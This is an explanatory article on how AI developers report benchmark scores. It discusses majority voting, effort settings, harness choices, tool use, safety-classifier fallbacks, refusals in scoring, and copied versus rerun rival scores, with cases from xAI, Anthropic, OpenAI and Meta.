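Babuschkin was right that OpenAI had published shaded bars, but Data Phoenix noted that OpenAI's o3-mini chart used them to make a different point. It showed that o3-mini with one attempt beat the older o1 even when o1 had a 64-answer vote. In the original o1 post, OpenAI reported 64-answer vote scores (cons@64) for both the new model and the older GPT-4o. xAI's comparison included these scores only for the Grok models.

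Power overstated the case too. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini at high effort on the 2024 AIME, GPQA and the programming test LiveCodeBench. Power may have meant only the larger Grok 3, but a reader would not have guessed that xAI had a model that was strong even without the votes.

xAI could have filled the empty cell in the table. OpenAI was already selling access to o3-mini at $4.40 per million tokens of output (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). A 64-answer vote on the 30 problems of the two 2025 papers needs 1,920 answers, and if each had run to 50,000 tokens, the bill would have been about $420. Nobody knows what the result would have been. If voting had added as much for o3-mini as it did for Grok 3 mini, o3-mini would have scored about 95% and stayed ahead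 of both Grok models.

The labels were also incomplete. In the text, xAI labelled the 93.3% "cons@64" but gave no label for the 84.6% on GPQA or the 79.4% on LiveCodeBench. Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, written the day after the launch stream, asked what the shaded regions showed and noted that without details nobody could tell how much computation each model had used.

### Claude 4 and the scoring model

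Three months later, Anthropic used shaded bars for a different method. *Introducing Claude 4* gave headline SWE-bench scores of 72.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, and its chart showed higher scores in shading. According to the fine print, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* (2025), Anthropic had also sampled several answers per task on four benchmarks and had an internal scoring model select the best one. PromptHub, a company that sells prompt-management software, estimated that this added 7 or 8 points on the coding tests.

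Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts, as the commenter swyx complained in the Hacker News thread *Claude 4*. In the same comment, swyx also attributed the 72.5% to many attempts. That was probably a mistake, since Interconnects describes the lower figure in each pair as the standard one, but it shows how easily even an attentive reader can misattribute a score when two numbers share a bar.

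Interconnects called the presentation "arguably misleading" because customers could not use the system that produced the higher scores. The newsletter was less critical of the method, since a scoring model can pick an answer without an answer key and Anthropic could have sold the method as a product. OpenAI had set a precedent with o1 pro, the version of o1 in its most expensive subscription, which reportedly took the most common of several parallel answers.

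The newsletter Interconnects listed three reasonable ways to compare models: by the scores users will actually get, by each model's peak score, or in groups that use similar amounts of computation per question. Companies don't publish enough information for the third, so Interconnects ignores the shaded regions and compares the solid bars. This is a good rule of thumb for any chart of this type, and it would have put o3-mini ahead of both Grok models on the 2025 AIME.

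### How long the model may work

Raising the reasoning effort gives a model more computation within a single attempt, which can change a score more than voting does. *MathArena* measured o3-mini on the 2025 AIME at 48.33% with low effort, 76.67% with medium and 86.67% with high. All three are single-attempt scores for the same model, so an o3-mini score is hard to interpret without the effort level.

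Agents that work on long tasks also have limits on tokens, turns or hours. OpenAI blamed a turn limit for Sol's low score on recent browser exploits. On ExploitGym, another hacking test, it ran Astra and Sol without the benchmark's six-hour limit, and said in a footnote that this made little difference because the models are fast. The Claude scores in the same row have no such note, so they presumably come from runs with the limit.

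The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured how much such budgets matter. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tests six models on five benchmarks. The models are Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The paper also uses earlier runs of two hacking benchmarks, which bring the total to 12 models. It measures inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer, in tokens.

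Each model had five runs at every task under each of two conditions, all in the same simple harness. During a run it could submit an answer, keep working and submit again, up to 999 times. After each submission, the model received feedback on whether its answer was right in one condition, and only a message that the answer had been saved in the other. For most of the benchmarks, the token budgets were far larger than usual.

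| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain from the larger budget | Gain from ten short runs instead of one long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 18.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 6.3 points |
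| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 2.8 points |
| HealthBench, hard version (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 28.3 points |

For the last column, the researchers split a fixed budget between ten separate runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. This is stricter than the pass@k in most release reports, where k attempts use about k times the computation of one.

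Small budgets greatly understated models' ability on two of the five benchmarks and barely did so on the others. These averages are rough. On FrontierMath, the gain from a larger budget varied across models by about as much as the average gain, and the study used only 12 of the problems, so each counts for more than eight percentage points. The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no feedback and might have gone on to replace a right answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission in a side analysis, solve rates fell on most benchmarks.

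Telling the model that its answer was wrong helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Few users can get such feedback on expert questions, though a programmer with a good set of tests has something close to it.

The study also helps explain why failures cluster, as they did on SRE-Bench. The software ended a run when a model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. Among the runs that failed even with feedback, this happened in 99% on SWE-Bench Pro and 86% on FrontierMath, as models kept submitting versions of an answer they had been told was wrong. On Terminal-Bench the share was 61%, and the other failed runs used up their tokens.

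Budgets can change how far apart two models look. Newer models usually gained more from large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more reliably. Older models gained more from several separate attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A developer that compares its new model with its predecessor at a small budget may therefore understate the improvement, and using pass@10 would probably understate it too. Six models are too few to be confident about the size of these effects, but the benefit of separate attempts fell with release date on all five benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets and comparing generations of models at equal budgets.

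### "The maximum at any effort"

OpenAI reported each model's best score at any effort setting in its GPT-6 Astra tables. It does not state which settings produced those scores or how many it tried.

Taking the maximum across settings can raise a score for a real reason, because different tests suit different settings. Fable 5.1, for example, scored highest on FrontierCode at medium effort. A model might score 60% on test A and 64% on test B at high effort, and 50% and 70% at low effort. Under OpenAI's rule, its column would show 60% and 70%. No single setting achieves both scores, and a customer who always chooses high effort would get 64% on test B.

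Reporting the highest of several scores also raises the reported score by chance. Suppose a model is equally good at five effort settings, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest of the five scores will be about 1.2 points too high, compared with about 0.6 points for the higher of two. A model tested at five settings therefore gains about 0.6 points on an equally good rival tested at two. The size of the effect depends on the benchmark, but some rows in OpenAI's tables are that close. Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.3 points on DeepSWE and by 0.7 on GPQA Diamond.

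The argument for the rule is that it shows what a user can get. Anyone who pays for the model can turn the effort up or down, whereas few people will run a question 64 times and count the votes. Interconnects' first standard is that scores should be the ones users will get, and the maximum over effort settings meets it much better than cons@64 does. A single fixed setting wouldn't be neutral either, since "high" at one company need not mean the same amount of computation as it does at another.

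I find this mostly convincing, with a reservation about cost.

A user who wants the maximum score has to pay for it, wait for it, and know in advance which setting suits the task. OpenAI gives some of this information for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, on which Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task and Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Charts that plot score against cost give similar information for a range of settings.

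A developer could print the chosen effort setting next to each score, which would add one word per cell. Choosing the setting on one set of runs and reporting the score from a fresh set would remove the gain that comes from picking a setting that scored well by chance.

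## What software was the model run in, and is the tested version the one on sale?

In September 2026 ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%, after running the model in two different harnesses. On benchmarks where a model works through many steps, the harness can now matter more than the prompt or the reasoning effort. A score can also mislead when the tested model differs from the one customers can use.

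### What the harness does between steps

In an agent test, the model and the harness exchange many messages. The model retains nothing between requests, so it can use its earlier steps only if the harness or the provider's servers supply them again.

The harness, the software the model is run in, determines what the model can do. Fixing a small fault in a tool can raise a score with no change to the model. Anthropic revised a Mythos score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, after fixing a bug in the tool that zooms in on the screen and raising the limit on what the model could write per turn from 16,000 tokens to 128,000.

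The harness also determines what the model can look back at. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a task outgrows the window, the harness can drop the oldest messages (truncation) or have the model summarise the history and continue from the summary (compaction). Truncation loses whatever the model learned early on. Compaction loses detail, and OpenAI acknowledges that its own summaries can leave out why an attempted fix failed. At Astra's launch, it added an experimental feature to Codex that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier windows.

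Reasoning models write private reasoning before each action. This reasoning is another kind of memory, which a harness can either keep for the next step or discard.

A harness can also lower a model's score by causing timeouts, which count as failures. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks. Anthropic used to run Terminal-Bench in a harness called Terminus-2, but found that at the "xhigh" effort setting it produced 2.7 times as many timeouts as mini-SWE-agent, because of the way Terminus-2 waits for commands to finish. Anthropic switched to mini-SWE-agent for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

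Some harnesses run several copies of a model at once. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% as a single agent and 88.5% when several copies shared the work. In the same table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84.4% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.9%, so Opus 4.8 ranks last of the three on its single-agent score and first on its multi-agent score. Anthropic labels both scores and says that the extra agents use more tokens.

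The choice of harness sometimes makes little difference. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Codex. In mini-SWE-agent, it scored 83% when Anthropic ran it and 81% when the benchmark's maintainers did. The two mini-SWE-agent scores were further apart than Anthropic's score and the Codex score.

### "No tools" and "with tools"

Release reports most often mention the harness in a label such as "no tools" or "with tools". On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields, a model without tools has only its training and reasoning, while a model with tools can usually also search the web and run code. Anthropic's June 2026 system card gives both scores for five models.

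| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 points |

Giving the models tools changes their order in two places. Mythos 5 leads its predecessor, Mythos Preview, without tools and trails it by a negligible 0.2 points with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro is 3 points ahead of GPT-5.5 without tools and 0.8 behind with them. A chart that mixed scores with and without tools could be more misleading, since GPT-5.5 with tools beats Opus 4.8 without them.

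The label "with tools" covers many possible setups. Anthropic gave its models web search, a tool for fetching pages, code execution and a way to call tools from within code, and capped each question at a million tokens. Because the exam's questions have been public since early 2025, a model with web access might find the answers instead of working them out. Anthropic therefore blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had another Claude model read every transcript, and marked wrong any answer taken from such a source. It copied the GPT and Gemini scores from published results, so those models may have had different tools and protection against leaks.

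OpenAI's launch table for Astra lists this exam only in a "w/ tools" row. Astra scores 57.2%, behind Fable 5.1 at 65.0%, Fable 5 at 63.8% and Opus 5 at 63.6%. The row has no footnote listing the tools, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from the search setup.

Anthropic notes that outsiders can't reproduce even its no-tools results through its public interface, because some questions take the model longer than the one hour the interface allows.

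### How OpenAI tripled a score without changing the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a way to win. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with that baseline.

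The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that ARC Prize gave every model the same system prompt and no custom software in its official harness, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence and not that of the people who build software around it. A test with Duke University supported this choice. With a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

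GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. Sol's result puzzled OpenAI's staff because it had finished much longer video games, so they looked through its attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two causes. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so Sol gradually lost its past moves as well.

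OpenAI built its own version of the harness, which kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of truncation. On the 25 public games, Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, and any developer can turn them on.

The Decoder reported this as a claim that Sol had beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which held the record at 30.2%. But the two models were run in different harnesses and, it seems, on different games, because ARC Prize uses a separate, unpublished "semi-private" set for its official leaderboard. Sol's score in the official harness was 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard. If the new settings had helped in the same proportion on both sets, Sol's 38.3% would correspond to about 22% on the leaderboard, which is below Opus 5. That is a crude estimate, but it shows that the data did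 not establish the headline claim.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted most of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer. He conceded that letting each provider use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", which he could accept if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

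### Astra's two scores

When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's features, which for Astra were preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
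|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

In the Standard harness, scores range from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on reasoning effort. In the Provider Adapter they differ by only 3.2 points. Astra with reasoning effort set to "none" in the Provider Adapter scores 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The model should have little reasoning to preserve at "none", so preserved reasoning presumably adds little there, and much of the gain probably comes from how the harness handles the history.

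The higher-scoring runs also cost less. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. Within the Provider Adapter, each increase in effort lowered the cost, probably because working out a game sooner means fewer wasted turns.

ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run rather than average several. Differences of about a point among the Provider Adapter scores, such as between 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, could therefore be due to chance. OpenAI published the 99.9%, following its rule of taking the best score at any effort level.

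Astra's notes suggest how it managed as well as it did with limited memory. It wrote them in its own shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position and what the player is carrying. ARC Prize had seen other models do this, but found Astra's notes unusually precise. A model that takes good notes loses less when a harness discards its reasoning, so the 62.7% partly measures how well Astra takes notes.

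### The row in OpenAI's table

OpenAI's launch table lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. In a footnote on Astra's score, OpenAI says it ran the model in a harness that "changes two settings to better match real-world performance" and that the changes do not specifically target the benchmark. The footnote doesn't mention that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, or that Astra had scored 62.7% in that harness.

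OpenAI seems to have estimated the missing number, since a Hacker News commenter quoted a note on its chart with an estimate of around 30% for Sol in the harness used for Astra. This estimate makes three comparisons possible.

| Harnesses | Astra | Sol | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for both | 62.7% | 7.8% | 54.9 points |
| Provider's for both | 99.9% | about 30% (OpenAI's estimate) | about 70 points |
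| Provider's for Astra, Standard for Sol | 99.9% | 7.8% | 92.1 points |

The top row compares the two models like for like, using scores that ARC Prize measured. The middle row would also be like for like, but nobody has measured Sol's score. OpenAI's table uses the bottom row, where the gap is bigger than it would be under either rule applied consistently. Astra is far ahead of Sol in all three rows, so OpenAI had little to gain from mixing the rules.

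The mixed pair still spread widely. The technology news site TNW printed it without a caveat in its launch coverage, as it later acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Another figure spread similarly. OpenAI's post quotes Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. That result comes from the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, but the quotation doesn't mention a harness.

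### The case for each harness

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness, a shared and minimal interface, lets readers attribute differences in scores to the models. The harness supplies everything a player needs to solve a game and leaves the model to choose what to remember. ARC Prize thinks that an artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should manage under those conditions. If memory is part of the ability being tested, outside help with memory defeats the purpose of the test.

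OpenAI replies that its customers never encounter the conditions the plain harness creates. It trains its models to keep their reasoning through a conversation and sells them that way, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests them at a disadvantage. OpenAI also says it has previously traced a surprisingly low public score to a generic harness that dropped reasoning. OpenAI benefits if evaluators follow its advice to use its settings and newer interface, but the advice could still be right.

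A minimal harness can also favour one company by accident. The Decoder described a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's Sol through an older style of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If it had, the supposedly neutral setup hurt OpenAI's models more than Anthropic's.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether managing memory is the model's job. A researcher who wants to know what a model can work out unaided can reasonably say that it is. A customer choosing a product has no reason to care, and the 7.8% score would be a poor guide for them. ARC Prize now publishes both scores for a model and labels the harness, which settles most of the disagreement.

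But other software can add more than the Provider Adapter does. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness that took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. In PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model run its own code, Astra wrote maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, and points out that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. Opus 5's perfect score in Nvidia's harness therefore doesn't show whether Opus 5 is as good as Astra.

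Astra's 99.9% on the semi-private games came from the model and OpenAI's harness together. TNW's headline, which credits the harness and not the model, is too strong, because the model accounts for much of the result. Sol scored 38.3% with OpenAI's harness, though on the public games, and Astra scored eight times as high as Sol with ARC Prize's own harness.

### Llama 4 and o3

A buyer can at least turn on the settings that OpenAI used for Astra. In April 2025 Meta published a score for a model that nobody else could get. It had released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download, but the score in its announcement was for an "experimental chat version", which Meta said in the small print it had optimised for conversation. That version was rated 1417 on LMArena, a site where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models, which put it in second place.

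LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that this was a custom model tuned to what human voters like, and it tightened its own rules. It then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said that the company had fudged its Llama 4 results, according to TNW. The original rating was a real measurement, and Meta did print the word "experimental", but readers had no way of knowing that the downloadable version would rank 30 places lower.

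OpenAI's o3 is a less clear-cut case. When OpenAI previewed the model in December 2024, it reported a score above 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored below 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, measured the released model at about 10%.

Epoch AI suggested several explanations. OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or much more computation per problem. It had also run an earlier edition of the test, which had 180 problems, while Epoch AI used one with 290. OpenAI said that it had tuned the released o3 for speed and everyday use. These explanations could all be true, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed. Customers did not learn for four months that the 25% score came from a system that was never on sale.

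Developers sometimes state in current reports how the tested version differs from the one on sale. OpenAI says that it ran its GPT evaluations in its research environment or through its developer interface, and that ChatGPT may give slightly different output because its system prompts and tools differ. For two hacking tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, it ran Astra without its production safeguards. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The version on general sale refuses to write such attacks, so the score shows how dangerous the underlying model is, but not how the version sold to subscribers will perform.

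### One model under two names

Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests for topics such as hacking, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights without some of these safeguards, and only vetted partners can use it.

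The system card has a column for each, but only four benchmarks in its summary table have both scores.

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

On the first three benchmarks, the safeguards make almost no difference. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a classifier intervened in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished those tasks. The lead over GPT-5.5, which scored 83.4% in Codex, therefore depends on which column is used. It is 4.6 points for Mythos 5 and 0.9 for Fable 5, the model most people can buy.

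Fable 5 did worse than a simple mixture of the two models would predict. If the attempts without a fallback had succeeded 88.0% of the time and the others at Opus 4.8's average rate, the total would be 0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7, or 86.9%. With the same 88.0% assumption, the actual total of 84.3% means the attempts with a fallback succeeded only about 70% of the time. Perhaps the classifiers mostly flagged harder tasks, or a model does worse when it takes over a partly finished task. With 445 attempts, some of the gap could also be due to chance.

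For most of the coding and office tests below the first few rows, Anthropic gives only a Fable 5 score, while for the biology and health tests it gives only a Mythos 5 score. On the hard half of BioMysteryBench, a biology test, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%. Since Anthropic sends most biology requests made to Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, a Fable 5 customer should expect a score closer to 40%. The card also gives scores for both forms of the model on a legal benchmark, 16.9% and 13.3%, but these come from different sets of questions.

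When a table has a dash instead of a score, readers may assume a value. The trade magazine R&D World reprinted part of the table with an asterisk in place of each missing Fable 5 score, meaning that Fable 5 effectively matched Mythos 5 unless a classifier fired. On Humanity's Last Exam, one of the rows with an asterisk, Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions.

### Is a refusal a wrong answer?

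Outside testers had to decide what to do when Fable 5 declined a question. Anthropic's products automatically fall back to a weaker model, but a developer who calls Fable 5 directly gets a refusal unless they have turned the fallback on. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 tasks and solves 72 of the other 80, and a weaker model would solve 12 of the 20 it refused. The score is 72% if refusals count as failures, 90% if they are excluded, and 84% if the weaker model answers them.

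| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal is a failure | 72 of 100 | 72% |
| The weaker model's answer counts | 84 of 100 | 84% |
| Refused tasks don't count | 72 of 80 | 90% |

Vals AI published Fable 5's results under the first two rules. Its scores on the overall index were almost the same, 74.92% and 75.14%. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 ranked second with the fallback, at 93.18%, and 94th when refusals counted as failures, at 55.56%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports these figures.

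Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, reports results under the second and third rules. Fable 5 declined about 35% of the tasks. On the tasks it completed alone, it passed 22.8%, against 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for GPT-5.5. With the fallback tasks included, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 24.0%. The tasks that remain under the third rule may be easier or harder than the ones removed, so the comparison is fair only if the rivals' scores cover the same tasks.

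Testers can also apply the second rule by accident. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, records a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so anyone who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with the weaker model's work.

OpenAI's September tables handle the problem in three ways. They leave dashes for the Fable models on three science tests. On ExploitGym and ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding things on a screen, they print Mythos scores under the Fable names. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI let Opus 5 answer whatever Fable 5.1 refused. OpenAI discloses each choice in a footnote, and each is defensible for its test. But the Fable 5.1 column mixes scores from the product on sale, a blend of two models, and a restricted version that most customers can't use.

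Counting refusals as failures suits a developer who will call the model without a fallback, and the blended score suits someone using Anthropic's apps. Neither measures the underlying model, for which the Mythos score is the better guide. DeepLearning.AI's article says any score taken with the classifiers on may go out of date, because Anthropic can retune them at any time.

Benchmarks probably exaggerate how often ordinary users trigger the safeguards. Anthropic says the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions, while Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on science questions. Sessions and tasks are different units, but a test full of graduate-level chemistry will set off a chemistry classifier more often than everyday use does.

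Some testers could not run Fable 5. Anthropic keeps all prompts sent to the model for 30 days, and ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because it requires providers to retain nothing from its unpublished games.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, asked for separate scores for both forms on every benchmark, along with the share of attempts that set off a safeguard. Anthropic did this for Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the card lists scores of 88.0% and 84.3% for the two forms and 20.9% of attempts setting off a safeguard. Doing it for every benchmark would mean paying for a second set of runs, though a short note would be enough for tests that never trigger a classifier.

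## Which rival models and which tests are shown, and who measured them?

The developer of a new model chooses which rival models and which tests appear in its benchmark table. In August 2026 xAI launched Grok 4.6 with a table of ten tests, and Grok had the highest score on three. The table left out Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. With Opus 5 added, using scores from xAI's own model card, Grok would have come first on only one.

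### Earlier models, rivals and people

A developer's own earlier model is the easiest baseline to test fairly, because the company can run both models in the same harness at the same settings. The comparison also nearly always favors the new model, since few companies launch a flagship that does worse than the last one.

The detailed tables in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) have eight columns, all for OpenAI models. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects, compared with 69.1% for o3, the company's previous reasoning model. OpenAI also called GPT-5 state of the art in coding, but readers can't check this claim because the tables don't include other companies' models.

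The choice of baseline can change the size of a reported gain. GPT-5 scored 96.7% on the telecom part of τ²-bench, a customer service test. OpenAI pointed out that no model had scored above 49% when the benchmark came out two months earlier, a gap of about 48 points. But o3 scored 58.2% in OpenAI's table, so the gain over the previous model was 38.5 points. OpenAI also left the other two parts of τ²-bench out of the text of its post. GPT-5 was 0.9 points ahead of o3 on the retail part and 2.2 points behind it on the airline part.

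Scores for rival models are more useful to a buyer, but to include them a developer needs a fair score for a competitor's product. A human baseline suggests that the model has passed a natural threshold. How much that means depends on which people the baseline describes and whether anyone tested them.

### Rerunning a rival or copying its score

A developer that wants a rival in its table can test the rival itself or copy a score that someone has already published.

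Copying a rival's score from another source takes almost no work, and nobody can accuse the developer who copies it of running the rival badly. If the score comes from the rival's own developer, it is probably a good one, because that developer had a strong incentive to find settings that suit its model. But the reader often can't tell what those settings were, or whether they match the ones used for the other models in the table.

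A test's name can mislead readers. *The table was honest* (Onyx Digital Intelligence, 2026), a blog post about the Grok launch, lists Grok 4.6's scores of 26% on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 88.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 side by side. Anyone who copied a score without the version number could be off by more than 60 points. Version 3.0 was previously called FrontierBench, so the same tasks can appear under different names in two tables.

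A developer copying a rival's score can sometimes choose between published results. Opus 5 has two on DeepSWE, and OpenAI and xAI both printed the higher one, from Datacurve's leaderboard, which made their own models look worse by comparison.

A developer that reruns a rival's model controls the test conditions, but it may spend a few days learning to get good results from that model after spending months on its own. Google's 2023 score for GPT-4 on the MATH benchmark was about 15 points below Microsoft's, though the prompts differed, so the gap doesn't prove bias. Anthropic's score for GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierBench was higher than the benchmark maintainers' own score for that model.

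Rival models are never tested under exactly the same conditions. For its test of computer-use safety, OpenAI ran Astra and the Claude models in a generic harness based on computer tools that both companies offer to developers. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the companies' safeguards and tools still differ.

An outside evaluator can avoid the conflict of interest by running every model itself. It may still know some models better than others, and its harness may suit some of them better.

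### How often developers do each

*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) counts these practices in 40 reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The reports came from the documentation of the Hugging Face transformers library, a widely used collection of model code. On 13 November 2026 the library had 171 language-model architectures, 91 of which linked to a paper on a preprint server. Türkoğlu removed duplicates, papers from before 2020 and papers about a single component, then drew 40 of the remaining 64 reports at random, with each period represented in proportion to its number of reports.

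Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, then read every report separately and answered the same questions about it. They had to give a word-for-word quotation and a page number for each answer, and a script checked that the quotation was there. A third model, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements.

In eight of the 40 reports, the developer reran all the comparison models under one setup. In 22, it copied some or all of the comparison scores from elsewhere. The coders recorded neither for the other ten, mostly because they found nothing about where the scores came from. Eight reports included a third-party evaluation. The 2023 Mistral 7B report is the only one with both a full rerun and a third-party evaluation.

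Most of the 22 reports with copied scores also included scores that the developer had measured itself. A table that mixes the two may be harder to interpret than a table of copied scores, because neighbouring cells can come from different procedures. Türkoğlu proposes, among other reporting rules, that developers mark copied scores.

The counts are approximate. The two AI coders disagreed about reruns for six of the 40 reports and about outside evaluation for three, and no person has checked their work. Sampling error is a smaller concern, because the sample covers well over half of the eligible reports. A larger concern is that 80 architectures have no linked paper and are probably less well documented. The count of eight in 40 may therefore make open-weight developers as a group look better than they are. It is not direct evidence about companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leading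 models are not open-weight.

Four of the ten reports from 2025 had full reruns, compared with four of the 28 from earlier years. That might be a trend towards better practice, though neither of the two reports from 2026 had a full rerun.

### Footnotes to the Astra table

OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra mix rerun and copied scores, and the footnotes are the main way to tell them apart. These four rows show how much the source of a Claude score can vary within one post.

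| Row | Claude scores printed | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 56.4% to 60.9% | OpenAI ran the models, and its GPT-5.4 graded the answers |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 70.2% (Opus 5 only) | The benchmark's authors, using the official settings |
| BenchCAD | 67.5% to 84.3% | A version with three modifications, which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 system card describes |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 67.4% to 73.7% | No footnote |

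HealthBench, a medical test, is the clearest case of a developer rerunning a benchmark on a rival's models. OpenAI says that it followed the benchmark's intended procedure for all the Claude models and adjusted every score for answer length. OpenAI created the benchmark and used one of its own models to mark the answers, which may have put Claude at a disadvantage. Even so, one Claude model, Fable 5, scored 60.9%, ahead of OpenAI's previous flagship, Sol, at 60.5%. Companies can also make mistakes when testing their own models, as OpenAI did with Astra on HealthBench.

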